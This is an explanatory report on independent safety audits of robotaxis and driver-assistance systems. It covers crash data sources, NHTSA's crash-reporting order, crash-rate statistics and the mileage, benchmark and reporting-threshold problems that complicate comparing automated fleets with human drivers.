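# Access to manufacturer usage and crash data for independent safety audits of automated driving systems

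## Automated driving data and what an independent audit examines

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving without a supervising driver, at least within set conditions. Robotaxis are the best-known use. Industry studies report that driverless fleets crash less often than human drivers do. Most of the evidence for or against that claim is in the operators' files: miles driven, sensor logs, video, software versions, and messages between vehicles and the remote staff who assist them. In an independent audit, a party that neither built nor operates the system examines safety claims and the evidence for them. The conclusions the auditor can reach depend on which of those files the auditor can see.

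Nearly 2,900 robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, were under federal investigation in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo had changed its software after its vehicles illegally passed stopped school buses, but reports of such passing continued, and investigators wanted to know whether the change had worked. There is no agreed method for determining how safe these vehicles are overall. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) notes that developers, universities and research institutes use different methods and benchmarks and reach different findings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is still planning a rulemaking to seek public comment on how to assess the performance of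 automated driving systems and which metrics to track, according to the Office of Management and Budget's 2026 regulatory agenda.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that NHTSA follows, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). For an audit, the important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise throughout. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is an example, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey into the remote staff of seven companies, criticizes Tesla's marketing because the feature requires constant human supervision despite its name. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in some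 circumstances, but a human must take back control on request. A Level 4 ADS, such as a Waymo robotaxi carrying a passenger with nobody at the wheel, does all the driving within its limits and needs no human ready to take over. Level 5, which means driving anywhere in any conditions, was not in use on any public road as of July 2025.

The SAE automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the freeway and at Level 0 in the driveway. The level also depends on the role the design assigns to the human, regardless of how well the human performs it. SAE therefore still counts a person who stops watching the road while using driver assistance as the driver.

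Automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver-assistance systems leave very different evidence. Fleet telemetry is the data that vehicles record and send to the company about their movements, system state and surroundings. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that ADS vehicles typically produce a great deal of it. Many Level 2 cars record little about whether the driver-assistance feature was on. They also mostly belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may never learn that one has crashed.

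Every automated feature also has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighborhood in good weather, and treats the level and the ODD together as the developer's promise to the public. An auditor needs both, because the interpretation of a crash in heavy rain depends on whether the developer promised that the feature could handle rain or the vehicle should not have been out in it.

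### One collision and the records it leaves

In a hypothetical crash, a delivery van blocks a driverless robotaxi's lane on a wet weekday evening. The robotaxi stops, sends a query to a remote assistant and receives an answer. It then pulls out slowly and knocks down a cyclist, who goes to hospital with a broken wrist.

The event data recorder (EDR) is the most familiar of the records. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety estimates that over 99 percent of vehicles have one. It stores data such as speed, braking and throttle position from the moments before a crash, but it doesn't record the vehicle's surroundings. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) describes the original federal requirement, which was five seconds of data at two samples a second. A stricter requirement, which most manufacturers must phase in between September 2028 and September 2031, calls for twenty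 seconds at ten samples a second. But the recorder saves data only if the impact reaches a trigger threshold or sets off an airbag or similar restraint, and a low-speed collision with a cyclist may do neither.

The U.S. *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* made EDR data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. This protects the privacy of people who own family cars, but a robotaxi's owner is usually the operating company or a business partner, so the rule gives control of the data to the party whose safety is in question. Mondaq's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015 Addresses Privacy Concerns* lists the exceptions that allow others to access the data: a court or administrative order, the owner's consent, a federally authorized investigation, medical care after a crash, and traffic safety research that does not disclose personal information. The research exception permits access but does not require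 any company to open its cars to a researcher.

Sensor and video logs are far richer. An ADS may draw on cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning. From these logs an engineer could work out when the system detected our cyclist, what it classified the cyclist as and which path it predicted. The company holds the logs, and outsiders normally see only what it releases or what an authority compels it to produce. Other cameras sometimes record a crash, but an auditor cannot count on that. When a Waymo vehicle struck a student near a school in Santa Monica, the NTSB (the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator) had video of the impact. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that some of the footage came from the school's surveillance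 camera.

A system-state log records whether the ADS was in control, what it was doing and whether any part had failed. When someone is behind the wheel, the log shows whether the human or the machine was driving. An IEEE engineering group asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for storing such data, with timestamped flags that distinguish human from machine operation. NHTSA declined in May 2026, saying the request fell outside the scope of its EDR rule. The rule therefore leaves the logs under the companies' control, and the companies decide who sees them unless they face a legal demand.

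Developers often update their software, and a new version may perform differently from the old one, so a record of past miles is a less reliable guide to the vehicle now on the road. In the school bus investigation, almost everything depends on which version a vehicle was running on a given day. The company always has this information. NHTSA receives it in federal crash reports, though a company may ask the agency to withhold it from the public as confidential business information.

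An independent audit also examines the remote-assistance log. Remote assistants generally do not steer or brake. They answer questions, approve maneuvers or clarify a confusing scene while the ADS keeps driving. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, whereas Waymo, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), said it had never used remote driving to perform driving tasks. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that a remote assistant in Michigan replied "No" and the vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A bystander would have blamed the car's perception, but the log points to a human error and to a system that acted on it. Operators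 do not share these logs, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

The remaining records come from outside the company. A police officer who attends our collision writes down the place, the time, the injuries and what people said. The police keep the report, but the people involved and their insurers can normally get a copy, and in many places others can too. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, treats most crash facts as already widely available from the police and public databases. However, the officer did not see the collision and cannot read the vehicle's logs at the roadside, and there may be no police report for a minor bump.

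If the cyclist claims for the injury, the insurer opens a file. The claimant and the company see their own parts of it, and outsiders see at most aggregate figures. A claim is valuable evidence because the injured person starts it, so it can reveal a collision that the company missed or misjudged. Under the federal order, a claim or lawsuit counts as notice of a crash even if the company has not verified the facts.

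### Three questions an auditor may ask

To check whether a company reported every incident it should have, an auditor needs at least the reporting criteria, the company's complete internal list of incidents, and outside records, such as police reports or insurance claims, for the same streets and dates. Comparing these reveals crashes that appear in the outside records but not in the company's reports. To find crashes that everyone missed, the auditor needs raw telemetry, such as every sudden jolt or hard stop during a few weeks of the auditor's choosing. With Level 2 driver assistance, even a scrupulous manufacturer may be unable to show that its list is complete, and one with good telemetry may report more crashes than a rival that relies on customers to report them. NHTSA warns readers of its data about this.

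*Is the crash rate lower than a suitable human rate?* The auditor needs complete crash counts by severity, exposure data (how much the fleet drove, usually in vehicle miles traveled, and where and when) and a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers used for comparison. Most of the difficulty is in choosing a suitable benchmark. Robotaxis work in limited areas, so a national average for human drivers includes roads and conditions that the fleet never encounters. Both rates must also use the same definition of a crash. Federal crash reports provide crash counts but not the mileage needed to calculate a rate, since the order does not require companies to submit it. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, asked Congress to make companies report the hours and miles for which the computer was driving.

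An independent audit examines whether the company's safety argument is sound. Many safety engineers want developers to present that argument as a safety case. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Developers divide the main claim into progressively smaller ones until they have covered every known hazard and stated what remains unknown. An auditor needs at least the argument, the evidence for each claim, and enough operating records to look for counterexamples.

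Waymo stated in the Markey inquiry that its ADS can reject a remote assistant's suggestion, which is a sensible safeguard in principle. In Austin, however, a Waymo vehicle followed a remote assistant's wrong answer and passed a school bus. This case does not refute Waymo's claim, because the company did not say that the system catches every bad suggestion. An auditor would want to know how often the system fails to catch them, which requires counts of all suggestions, wrong suggestions and wrong suggestions that the vehicles acted on. The companies refuse to disclose how often remote staff intervene, so an auditor cannot begin this calculation.

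A fleet that does well on one of these questions may do poorly on another. Nobody crashed in the Austin incident, and a fleet could report every collision and have an excellent crash rate but still pass school buses. D'Agostino and colleagues call crashes, injuries and deaths lagging metrics because they record failures that have already happened. Leading metrics, such as near misses, hard braking and unplanned stops, give earlier warning, but companies hold almost all of the data on them.

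### Access and independence

Records reach outsiders by several routes. One is publication, as when NHTSA posts its crash report files for download. Anyone can then repeat an analysis and catch mistakes in it, but the published files omit personal details and whatever the agency is treating as confidential. Another is disclosure to a regulator, which may see the confidential parts and has legal power to demand more, though the public then has to rely on the regulator's judgment. Senator Markey's letters had less force, and the companies answered only the questions they chose to answer.

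A company can let an outsider of its choice examine internal records under a confidentiality agreement. This can give an auditor the most detailed access, including raw logs and engineering documents, but the agreement limits what the auditor may repeat. A court order can force an unwilling company to hand over records. It normally covers only the matters in dispute in one case, perhaps one crash, and the judge may restrict who sees the material. Some cases never reach a court order. Koopman complained that private arbitration may not permit a technical analysis and, when it does, keeps defects out of public discussion.

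An auditor with excellent access to data may still have little independence. Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor and the main author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, told Congress that long-term safety needs independent assessment alongside regulation and access to the courts. Koopman has also worked with General Motors, and such ties are hard to avoid because universities and research institutes have often evaluated vehicles in partnership with the developers. The terms of the work are a better test of independence than industry ties, since excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people able to read the logs.

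Payment from the audited company does the most harm when the auditor's fee or next contract depends on a favorable result. That condition is perhaps more revealing than who pays, since companies pay their financial auditors too. A body that answers to a public decision-maker has less to lose from an unfavorable finding. D'Agostino and colleagues point to the nuclear and maritime industries, where independent oversight bodies evaluate safety cases and make recommendations on compliance.

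If a company selects the hundred incidents that an auditor reviews, the auditor can report on them honestly and still mislead, and readers of the findings could not detect it. Auditors avoid this problem if they can draw their own sample from the full set of records and check that the set is complete. Letting companies suppress audits they dislike creates a similar bias across the whole public record, even if every auditor did careful work, because the published audits will tend to be the favorable ones. A company can have good reasons to remove trade secrets or the faces of passers-by from a report before its release, but the auditor is not independent if the company can also remove the conclusion.

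## Why crash counts need mileage data

Suppose two robotaxi companies each report 50 crashes in the same year, but one fleet drove 10 million miles and the other drove 25 million. The first fleet's crash rate was 5 per million miles, and the second's was 2. Federal crash reports omit mileage, so anyone using them alone would see the same crash count for both companies and couldn't calculate either rate.

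*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts more than 2,400 crashes reported under the federal order between July 2021 and November 2023 for cars with driver assistance, and nearly 340 for vehicles with an ADS. This seven-to-one ratio doesn't show which technology is safer, because far more cars have Level 2 features and the counts don't account for how far either group drove.

The lack of mileage data also limits careful studies. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined 736 federally reported ADS crashes and identified those that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Carrier Management (2026) lists 89 for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies. Only Waymo had published enough mileage for the researchers to calculate a crash rate, so Zoox's 10 crashes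 might reflect careful driving or very little driving.

Some outsiders estimate the mileage themselves. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) interpolates between the cumulative mileage totals that Waymo discloses to estimate the miles driven during the period of the federal crash counts. This method works only for companies that disclose totals, and the result depends on a guess about how the miles accumulated between disclosures. For example, if a fleet is growing fast, a straight line between two totals overestimates its early miles and so underestimates its early crash rate.

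An auditor can learn a few things without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines whether driverless vehicles have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, a comparison that can include every company that files federal reports. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the driverless total, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a smaller share. But each share depends on how often every other type of crash happens. If other drivers started rear-ending robotaxis twice as often, the single-vehicle share would fall even if the number of single-vehicle crashes stayed the same.

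Jang also tried a substitute for mileage called quasi-induced exposure, which uses the number of times other vehicles run into a car as a proxy for how much it drives. In the more serious rear-end crashes, ADS vehicles struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time they were struck, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, a Waymo team, had already doubted in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the method suits automated driving, because an ADS controls the whole driving task and it is hard to find a type of crash that the technology doesn't affect. If a robotaxi brakes abruptly, more drivers will hit it from behind, and the method will count those collisions as extra mileage. Jang found that ADS vehicles in rear-end crashes were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary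 at impact. That is mildly reassuring, but a car can brake too hard and still be moving when another vehicle hits it.

### What 50 crashes can show

Luck plays a part in crashes, so a fleet whose underlying risk never changed would still have more of them in some years than in others. The usual model for this is the Poisson distribution, which suits events that are rare, independent of one another and steady in their average rate. If a fleet's true rate is *r* crashes per mile and it drives *m* miles, the expected number of crashes is *rm*, and the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

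P(*k*) = e^(−*rm*) × (*rm*)^*k* / *k*!

In this model, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of the expected count. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, therefore approximates the 95 percent confidence interval for more than about 30 events as the observed count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For 50 crashes, the margin is 1.96 × √50, or about 14, which gives a range of 36 to 64. Dividing by the miles driven gives 3.6 to 6.4 crashes per million miles for the 10-million-mile fleet and 1.4 to 2.6 for the 25-million-mile fleet.

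Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers in the four cities of the IIHS study. That rate falls within the 10-million-mile fleet's interval, so 50 crashes don't show whether that fleet is safer or more dangerous than local drivers. The 25-million-mile fleet's interval is entirely below the human rate, so the same 50 crashes are strong evidence that this fleet is safer.

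A crash rate based on only a handful of crashes is nearly all noise. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. Collision Repair Mag reports that this figure is based on about 555,000 miles. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, about two crashes would be expected over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would have changed Waymo's rate by nearly half.

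The Poisson model can also make a robotaxi fleet's safety record look more certain than it is. The model assumes that crashes are independent, which is roughly true of human drivers' mistakes. But every vehicle in a fleet may be running the same software, so one fault can cause a cluster of crashes within days. An outsider with only a yearly total can't check for such clusters, as a company can with its logs.

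### How many miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that a fleet may have none to count. In that case *k* is 0 and the Poisson formula shrinks to e^(−*rm*), the probability of driving *m* miles without a death when the true rate is *r*. An auditor who wants 95 percent confidence sets this probability at 0.05 and solves for the miles:

miles = −ln(0.05) / rate ≈ 3.0 / rate

Scanlon and colleagues give the 2024 US death rate as 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the formula requires about 250 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as the national average would have a one in twenty chance of driving that far without a death. The probability that a fleet with such a record is safer than average also depends on what there was reason to believe about it beforehand, so the record alone does not make that probability 95 percent.

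Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million miles in the same way, using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They estimated that 100 vehicles, a larger fleet than any known at the time, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far at 25 miles per hour, day and night. The nearly 2,900 Waymo robotaxis under investigation could cover 250 million miles in about five months at that pace, although no real taxi sustains it.

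The expected number of deaths in 250 million miles is three for an average fleet and 1.5 for a fleet twice as safe. The safer fleet would still have at least one death, and so fail the zero-death test, 78 percent of the time. One death does not rule out the same conclusion, but it raises the distance needed to about 395 million miles.

Most people want to know whether automated vehicles are better than human drivers by some worthwhile amount, and this takes far more driving. For a human rate *h* and a fleet rate *f*, Kalra and Paddock use

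miles = *f* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *f*))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human one, the study needs 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but the study then has only a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet only 5 percent better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. Even the 2,900 robotaxis would need about 18 years of continuous driving to reach 11 billion miles.

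An auditor can estimate the rate of less severe outcomes sooner because they happen more often. Human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's data had about 70 reported injuries for every death, so an auditor needs about one seventieth as many miles to estimate the injury rate as to estimate the death rate.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
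|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one, with 80 percent power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for studies of this kind, warns against using results for minor crashes to predict deaths, because minor and fatal crashes have partly different causes. A system could be excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions but no better than a person when a speeding driver runs a red light. Such a system would reduce injuries much more than deaths.

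### Counting the same thing on both sides

Even when the mileage is known, robotaxi and human crash rates may not be comparable, because the crashes may be counted differently. Suppose two cars drive a million miles each and then collide with each other. The police record one crash in 2 million miles, or 0.5 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi company counts crashes for each of its own vehicles, and by that method each car has had one crash per million miles. If an analyst compared the company's rate with the police rate, a robotaxi exactly as safe as these two cars would look twice as dangerous.

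A fair comparison between an automated fleet and human drivers counts crashed vehicles for both. The RAVE checklist gives the national vehicle-level rate as 1.8 times the crash-level rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* uses a crash-level human baseline of 2.1 crashes per million miles, so the comparable vehicle-level figure would be closer to 3.8 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Scanlon and colleagues list Kalra and Paddock's study among several with mismatched units. The 250-million-mile figure has this flaw because it is based on deaths per mile rather than vehicles in fatal crashes per mile. When two cars collide and one person dies, that counts as one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. A vehicle-level benchmark would usually be higher, so the required distance would be shorter.

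*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that another study, by Banerjee and colleagues, found automated test vehicles to be 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. The unit error accounts for only a factor of about two. A more likely cause is that California required companies to report test collisions with any amount of damage, while the human figures came from the police.

Drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if somebody is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22 percent of the 736 ADS crashes were definitely or possibly serious enough for a police report. In about half of the driverless Waymo crashes in an earlier study, which the RAVE checklist cites, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. NHTSA raised its own reporting thresholds in June 2025, so an auditor can't directly compare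 federal counts from before and after the change.

Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that they should. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) uses a federal estimate that about 60 percent of damage-only crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. To correct for this, an analyst divides the police count by the fraction of crashes reported, which multiplies the damage-only count by 2.5 and the injury count by about 1.5. But another estimate, from a study that recorded people's everyday driving, is that 84 percent of damage-only crashes go unreported, which would multiply that count by more than 6. A fleet with the same crash record could look worse than human drivers under one correction and much better under the other.

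An analyst can instead keep the human figures unchanged and remove trivial crashes from the robotaxi figures. Teoh and colleagues read each company's accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and they concede that this method will become impractical as the number of incidents grows. Jang gave a similar task to a language model, and the results exposed a weakness in the companies' accounts. Of the crashes for which the federal form named a police agency, the model classed 46 percent as not worth reporting to the police because the company's narrative never mentioned the police.

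Counts of serious crashes also need careful interpretation, whether they rely on tows or injuries. Companies often tow a robotaxi because a minor collision has disabled a sensor. In the federal data, Jang found 791 crashes after which only the ADS vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 after which the other party's vehicle did. Empty robotaxis do reduce injuries, since they have no occupants to hurt, but they would do so however badly they drove. About half of the driverless crashes involved a vehicle without passengers, which accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in injuries between ADS and human crashes.

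### Where and when the fleet drove

Human crash rates vary from street to street, so the rate a fleet should beat depends on where it drives. If human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in a city's quiet district and 8 in its busy one, and do half their driving in each, the city average is 5. A robotaxi fleet that does 80 percent of its driving in the busy district and the rest in the quiet one should be compared with a benchmark of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2, or 6.8. If the fleet has 6 crashes per million miles, its rate is worse than the city average but better than that of human drivers with the same split of miles.

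In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) adjusted the human crash benchmark for where Waymo, their employer, drives. They divided three counties into cells averaging about 1.3 square kilometers, estimated the human crash rate in each cell and weighted those rates by Waymo's driverless miles there. In San Francisco, the weighting raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38 percent.

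Adjusting for location did not always favor Waymo. Its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset neighborhood, where human crash rates are lower than in other parts of the city, so comparing the robotaxis with the county average would have made them look safer than a fair benchmark would. Waymo then expanded commercially into the denser northeast, and Scanlon and colleagues put the resulting baseline more than 30 percent above the county rate. An auditor who knew the crash count and total miles, but not where those miles were driven, would have expected the same crash rate throughout and might have blamed the software for an increase caused by driving in areas with higher crash rates.

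Time of day has a smaller effect. Waymo did 40.5 percent of its San Francisco driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1 percent for human drivers. Police-reported crashes were about 25 percent more frequent than average in those hours. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the benchmark by 7 percent.

These adjustments mostly make Waymo look better, so people who do not work there should check them. Outsiders can attempt this because the human data are public and Waymo has released its miles by cell. The adjustments have some weaknesses. The human traffic figures by hour date from 2016, the road-level counts omit many local streets, and Chen and colleagues could not adjust for place and time together, or for severe weather.

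Some of the extra danger at night comes from drivers who are drunk or tired, so a higher night-time benchmark gives the ADS credit for being neither. That is reasonable if the robotaxi replaces whoever would otherwise be driving, but less so if the auditor wants to know how well the system handles the road. For that purpose, Scanlon and colleagues point to a benchmark based on a sober, rested and attentive driver.

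The same Waymo group has begun to use local fatal crash rates instead of the national average. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives separate rates for the 50 most populous US urban areas.

### Reporting windows and selective results

The earlier fleet with 50 crashes in 25 million miles could have had 20 of them in the first 20 million miles and the other 30 in the last 5 million, after a faulty software update. Its vehicles would now be crashing 6 times per million miles, but its all-time rate would still be 2 per million, below the human rate of 4.06.

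No reporting window, the period that a study covers, suits every purpose. An all-time window uses every available mile but becomes slower to show a change as miles accumulate. Regulators are most likely to ask about a single software version, which requires a window limited to that version, but companies may replace it before it has driven far enough to test. A version withdrawn after a million miles without a death could, on the zero-event formula, still have a death rate 250 times the national average. There is also no agreed rule for how large a change makes a new version. As a compromise, Scanlon and colleagues describe a rolling window that covers the most recent miles across several versions.

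Anyone who chooses the window, cities, crash types or severity levels after seeing the data can choose the ones that favor the result they want. If a company makes 20 independent comparisons for a fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will cross the usual 5 percent threshold by luck, and the company can publish only that one. More data make this easier, because there are more ways to divide them. Scanlon and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators publish their benchmarks in advance, ideally before the fleet has driven any miles, and fix the window before any analysis. An auditor can then at least see which promised results were never published.

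The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is the closest thing to an agreed standard for such studies. It came out of a meeting in Washington in January 2024, and its authors include staff of Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities. The checklist has fifteen recommendations, divided into required and recommended items. A study must deal with differences in crash reporting, match its units, measure its uncertainty and, where doubt remains, lean toward underestimating the safety of the ADS. It must also state where the vehicles drove and whether a human was supervising, and describe its method fully enough for someone with the same data to repeat it.

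The checklist also asks for crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The choice matters because the same increase in miles per crash can reflect different drops in the crash rate. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by a quarter if the starting figure is 750,000, but by half if it is 250,000.

The checklist only recommends adjusting for differences in exposure and specifying which ADS the study evaluated. A study could therefore satisfy every requirement and still miss the shift in San Francisco or the faulty update in the example above. The leniency is understandable, since researchers often lack the data for either. No checklist for researchers can establish that the company's list of crashes was complete.

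### The data fields an auditor needs

Auditors could correct most of the errors above if they had the right data, including data on miles driven as well as crashes. Federal reports, for instance, record the software version of a vehicle that crashed, but an auditor cannot calculate a crash rate for that version without knowing how many miles vehicles drove with it. Companies must also fill in the fields the same way. When nobody was in the driver's seat, Waymo entered "none" as the type of operator and Cruise entered a remote operator, so Jang found that a search for "none" returned Waymo's crashes and almost no other company's. Counting incidents also takes some work, because several companies may report the same crash and later update their reports. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents.

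Most of these calculations need only totals for each small area and block of hours. None requires a company to publish the route of every trip, which could expose where its passengers live.

| Data field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Miles driven, by area and time of day | Comparing the fleet with people who drive on easier or harder roads |
| Whether the ADS, a supervising human or a remote operator was in control, for miles and crashes | Crediting driverless vehicles with the results of supervised tests |
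| Software version and date, for miles and crashes | Judging today's vehicles by the record of older software |
| One incident number across all reports of a crash | Counting the same crash twice |
| Every vehicle in the crash, on the human side as well | Comparing crashed vehicles with crashes |
| Injury level, airbag deployment and change of speed on impact | Comparing scrapes with crashes that reach the police |
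| Which vehicle needed a tow, and why | Mistaking a disabled sensor for serious damage |
| Number of people in each vehicle | Mistaking empty seats for safer driving |

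## Crash reports to the federal regulator

NHTSA's Standing General Order is the only national source of crash reports on automated vehicles, but the agency designed it to find defects, not to measure safety. US law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with dangerous defects and lets NHTSA order any person to file reports. In June 2021 the agency used that power to order companies to tell it promptly when a vehicle crashes with automation in use. According to NHTSA, timely notice of such crashes had been scarce and had varied by manufacturer.

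### Which crashes a company must report

The order binds only the companies NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in early 2026. They include carmakers such as Honda and Ford, robotaxi and truck developers, and suppliers such as Nvidia, because the law treats driving software as vehicle equipment. A start-up that is not on the list does not have to report until NHTSA adds it, and private owners and independent dealers never have to.

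In the earlier hypothetical, a robotaxi pulled out around a delivery van and knocked down a cyclist. Its operator must report the collision if it happened on a publicly accessible road, the ADS was engaged, the operator has notice of the crash, and the outcome is on the order's list.

A system counts as "engaged" if it was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because the system had handed back control, or a human had grabbed the wheel, a few seconds before the impact. NHTSA also requires a report if the driver tried and failed to switch the system on in those 30 seconds. The drawback is that some reports concern vehicles that a human was driving when they crashed.

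A crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The robotaxi does not have to touch anything. For example, its operator must report a collision between two cars behind it if the robotaxi's hard braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the collision.

The deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash, which may be long after the crash itself. Notice means information from any source in any form, even an unverified allegation, and can come from a vehicle signal, a customer's call, a news story or a lawsuit. The only exception is a crash that the company knows about solely from another company's report under the order. A company has to report only the information it receives, and NHTSA does not require it to seek more before or after it files. This hardly matters for a robotaxi fleet that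 sends data to its operator all day, but an owner who reports a crash involving Level 2 driver assistance may not mention that the system was on.

The severity of the crash determines whether the company must report it, and how fast.

| Outcome of the crash | ADS | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
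| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where the ADS vehicle crashed alone or hit another vehicle or object | Monthly | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |

Vulnerable road users include pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs. A crash is reportable if any vehicle involved is towed or has an airbag deploy, so a robotaxi operator must report a collision that leaves the robotaxi unmarked if the other car has to be towed. In the cyclist's case, the operator has five calendar days to report, and either the impact or the hospital visit would be enough for that deadline to apply. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month.

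If the operator later learns that the cyclist's injury was worse than it had thought, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. This duty applies only to crashes on the five-day list and covers nine fields, including injury severity, damage and the narrative. A company that reported a scrape in its monthly batch need not update its report if the repair bill is higher than expected. Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can lead to penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

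NHTSA publishes the reports monthly in spreadsheets, with separate files for ADS, for Level 2, and for reports that do not identify the system. It adds identifiers to link reports of the same incident and reports about the same vehicle, but these can fail if a company enters a vehicle's identification number incorrectly. The files give only the month and year of each crash, and companies may claim confidentiality for three fields, including the narrative. In the older files, some companies filed ADS crashes as Level 2 crashes and vice versa, so an auditor who does not check the classifications may count some driver-assistance crashes against automated driving.

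### What the 2025 amendment removed

The original order required faster reporting than the current one. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) describes a report due one day after notice for certain crashes, with an update on the tenth day. By the end of that year, NHTSA (2021) had decided to require only a single report, within five days, for crashes that were reportable only because of a tow or an airbag deployment. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, list a five-day report for less serious crashes among the changes in the second amendment, along with a new definition of "engaged". The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, eliminated the one-day report.

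It also reduced paperwork. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had both been reporting every Cruise crash, and Waymo's contractor for test drivers had been duplicating Waymo's reports. Now one company's report is normally enough. Companies no longer have to file updates when nothing has changed, or monthly reports when they have had no crashes. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. Auditors lose little from these changes, but a monthly report of no crashes was a company's formal statement that it knew of none, and an auditor could hold the company to it. The lack of a report could mean either that the company knew of no crashes or that somebody forgot to file.

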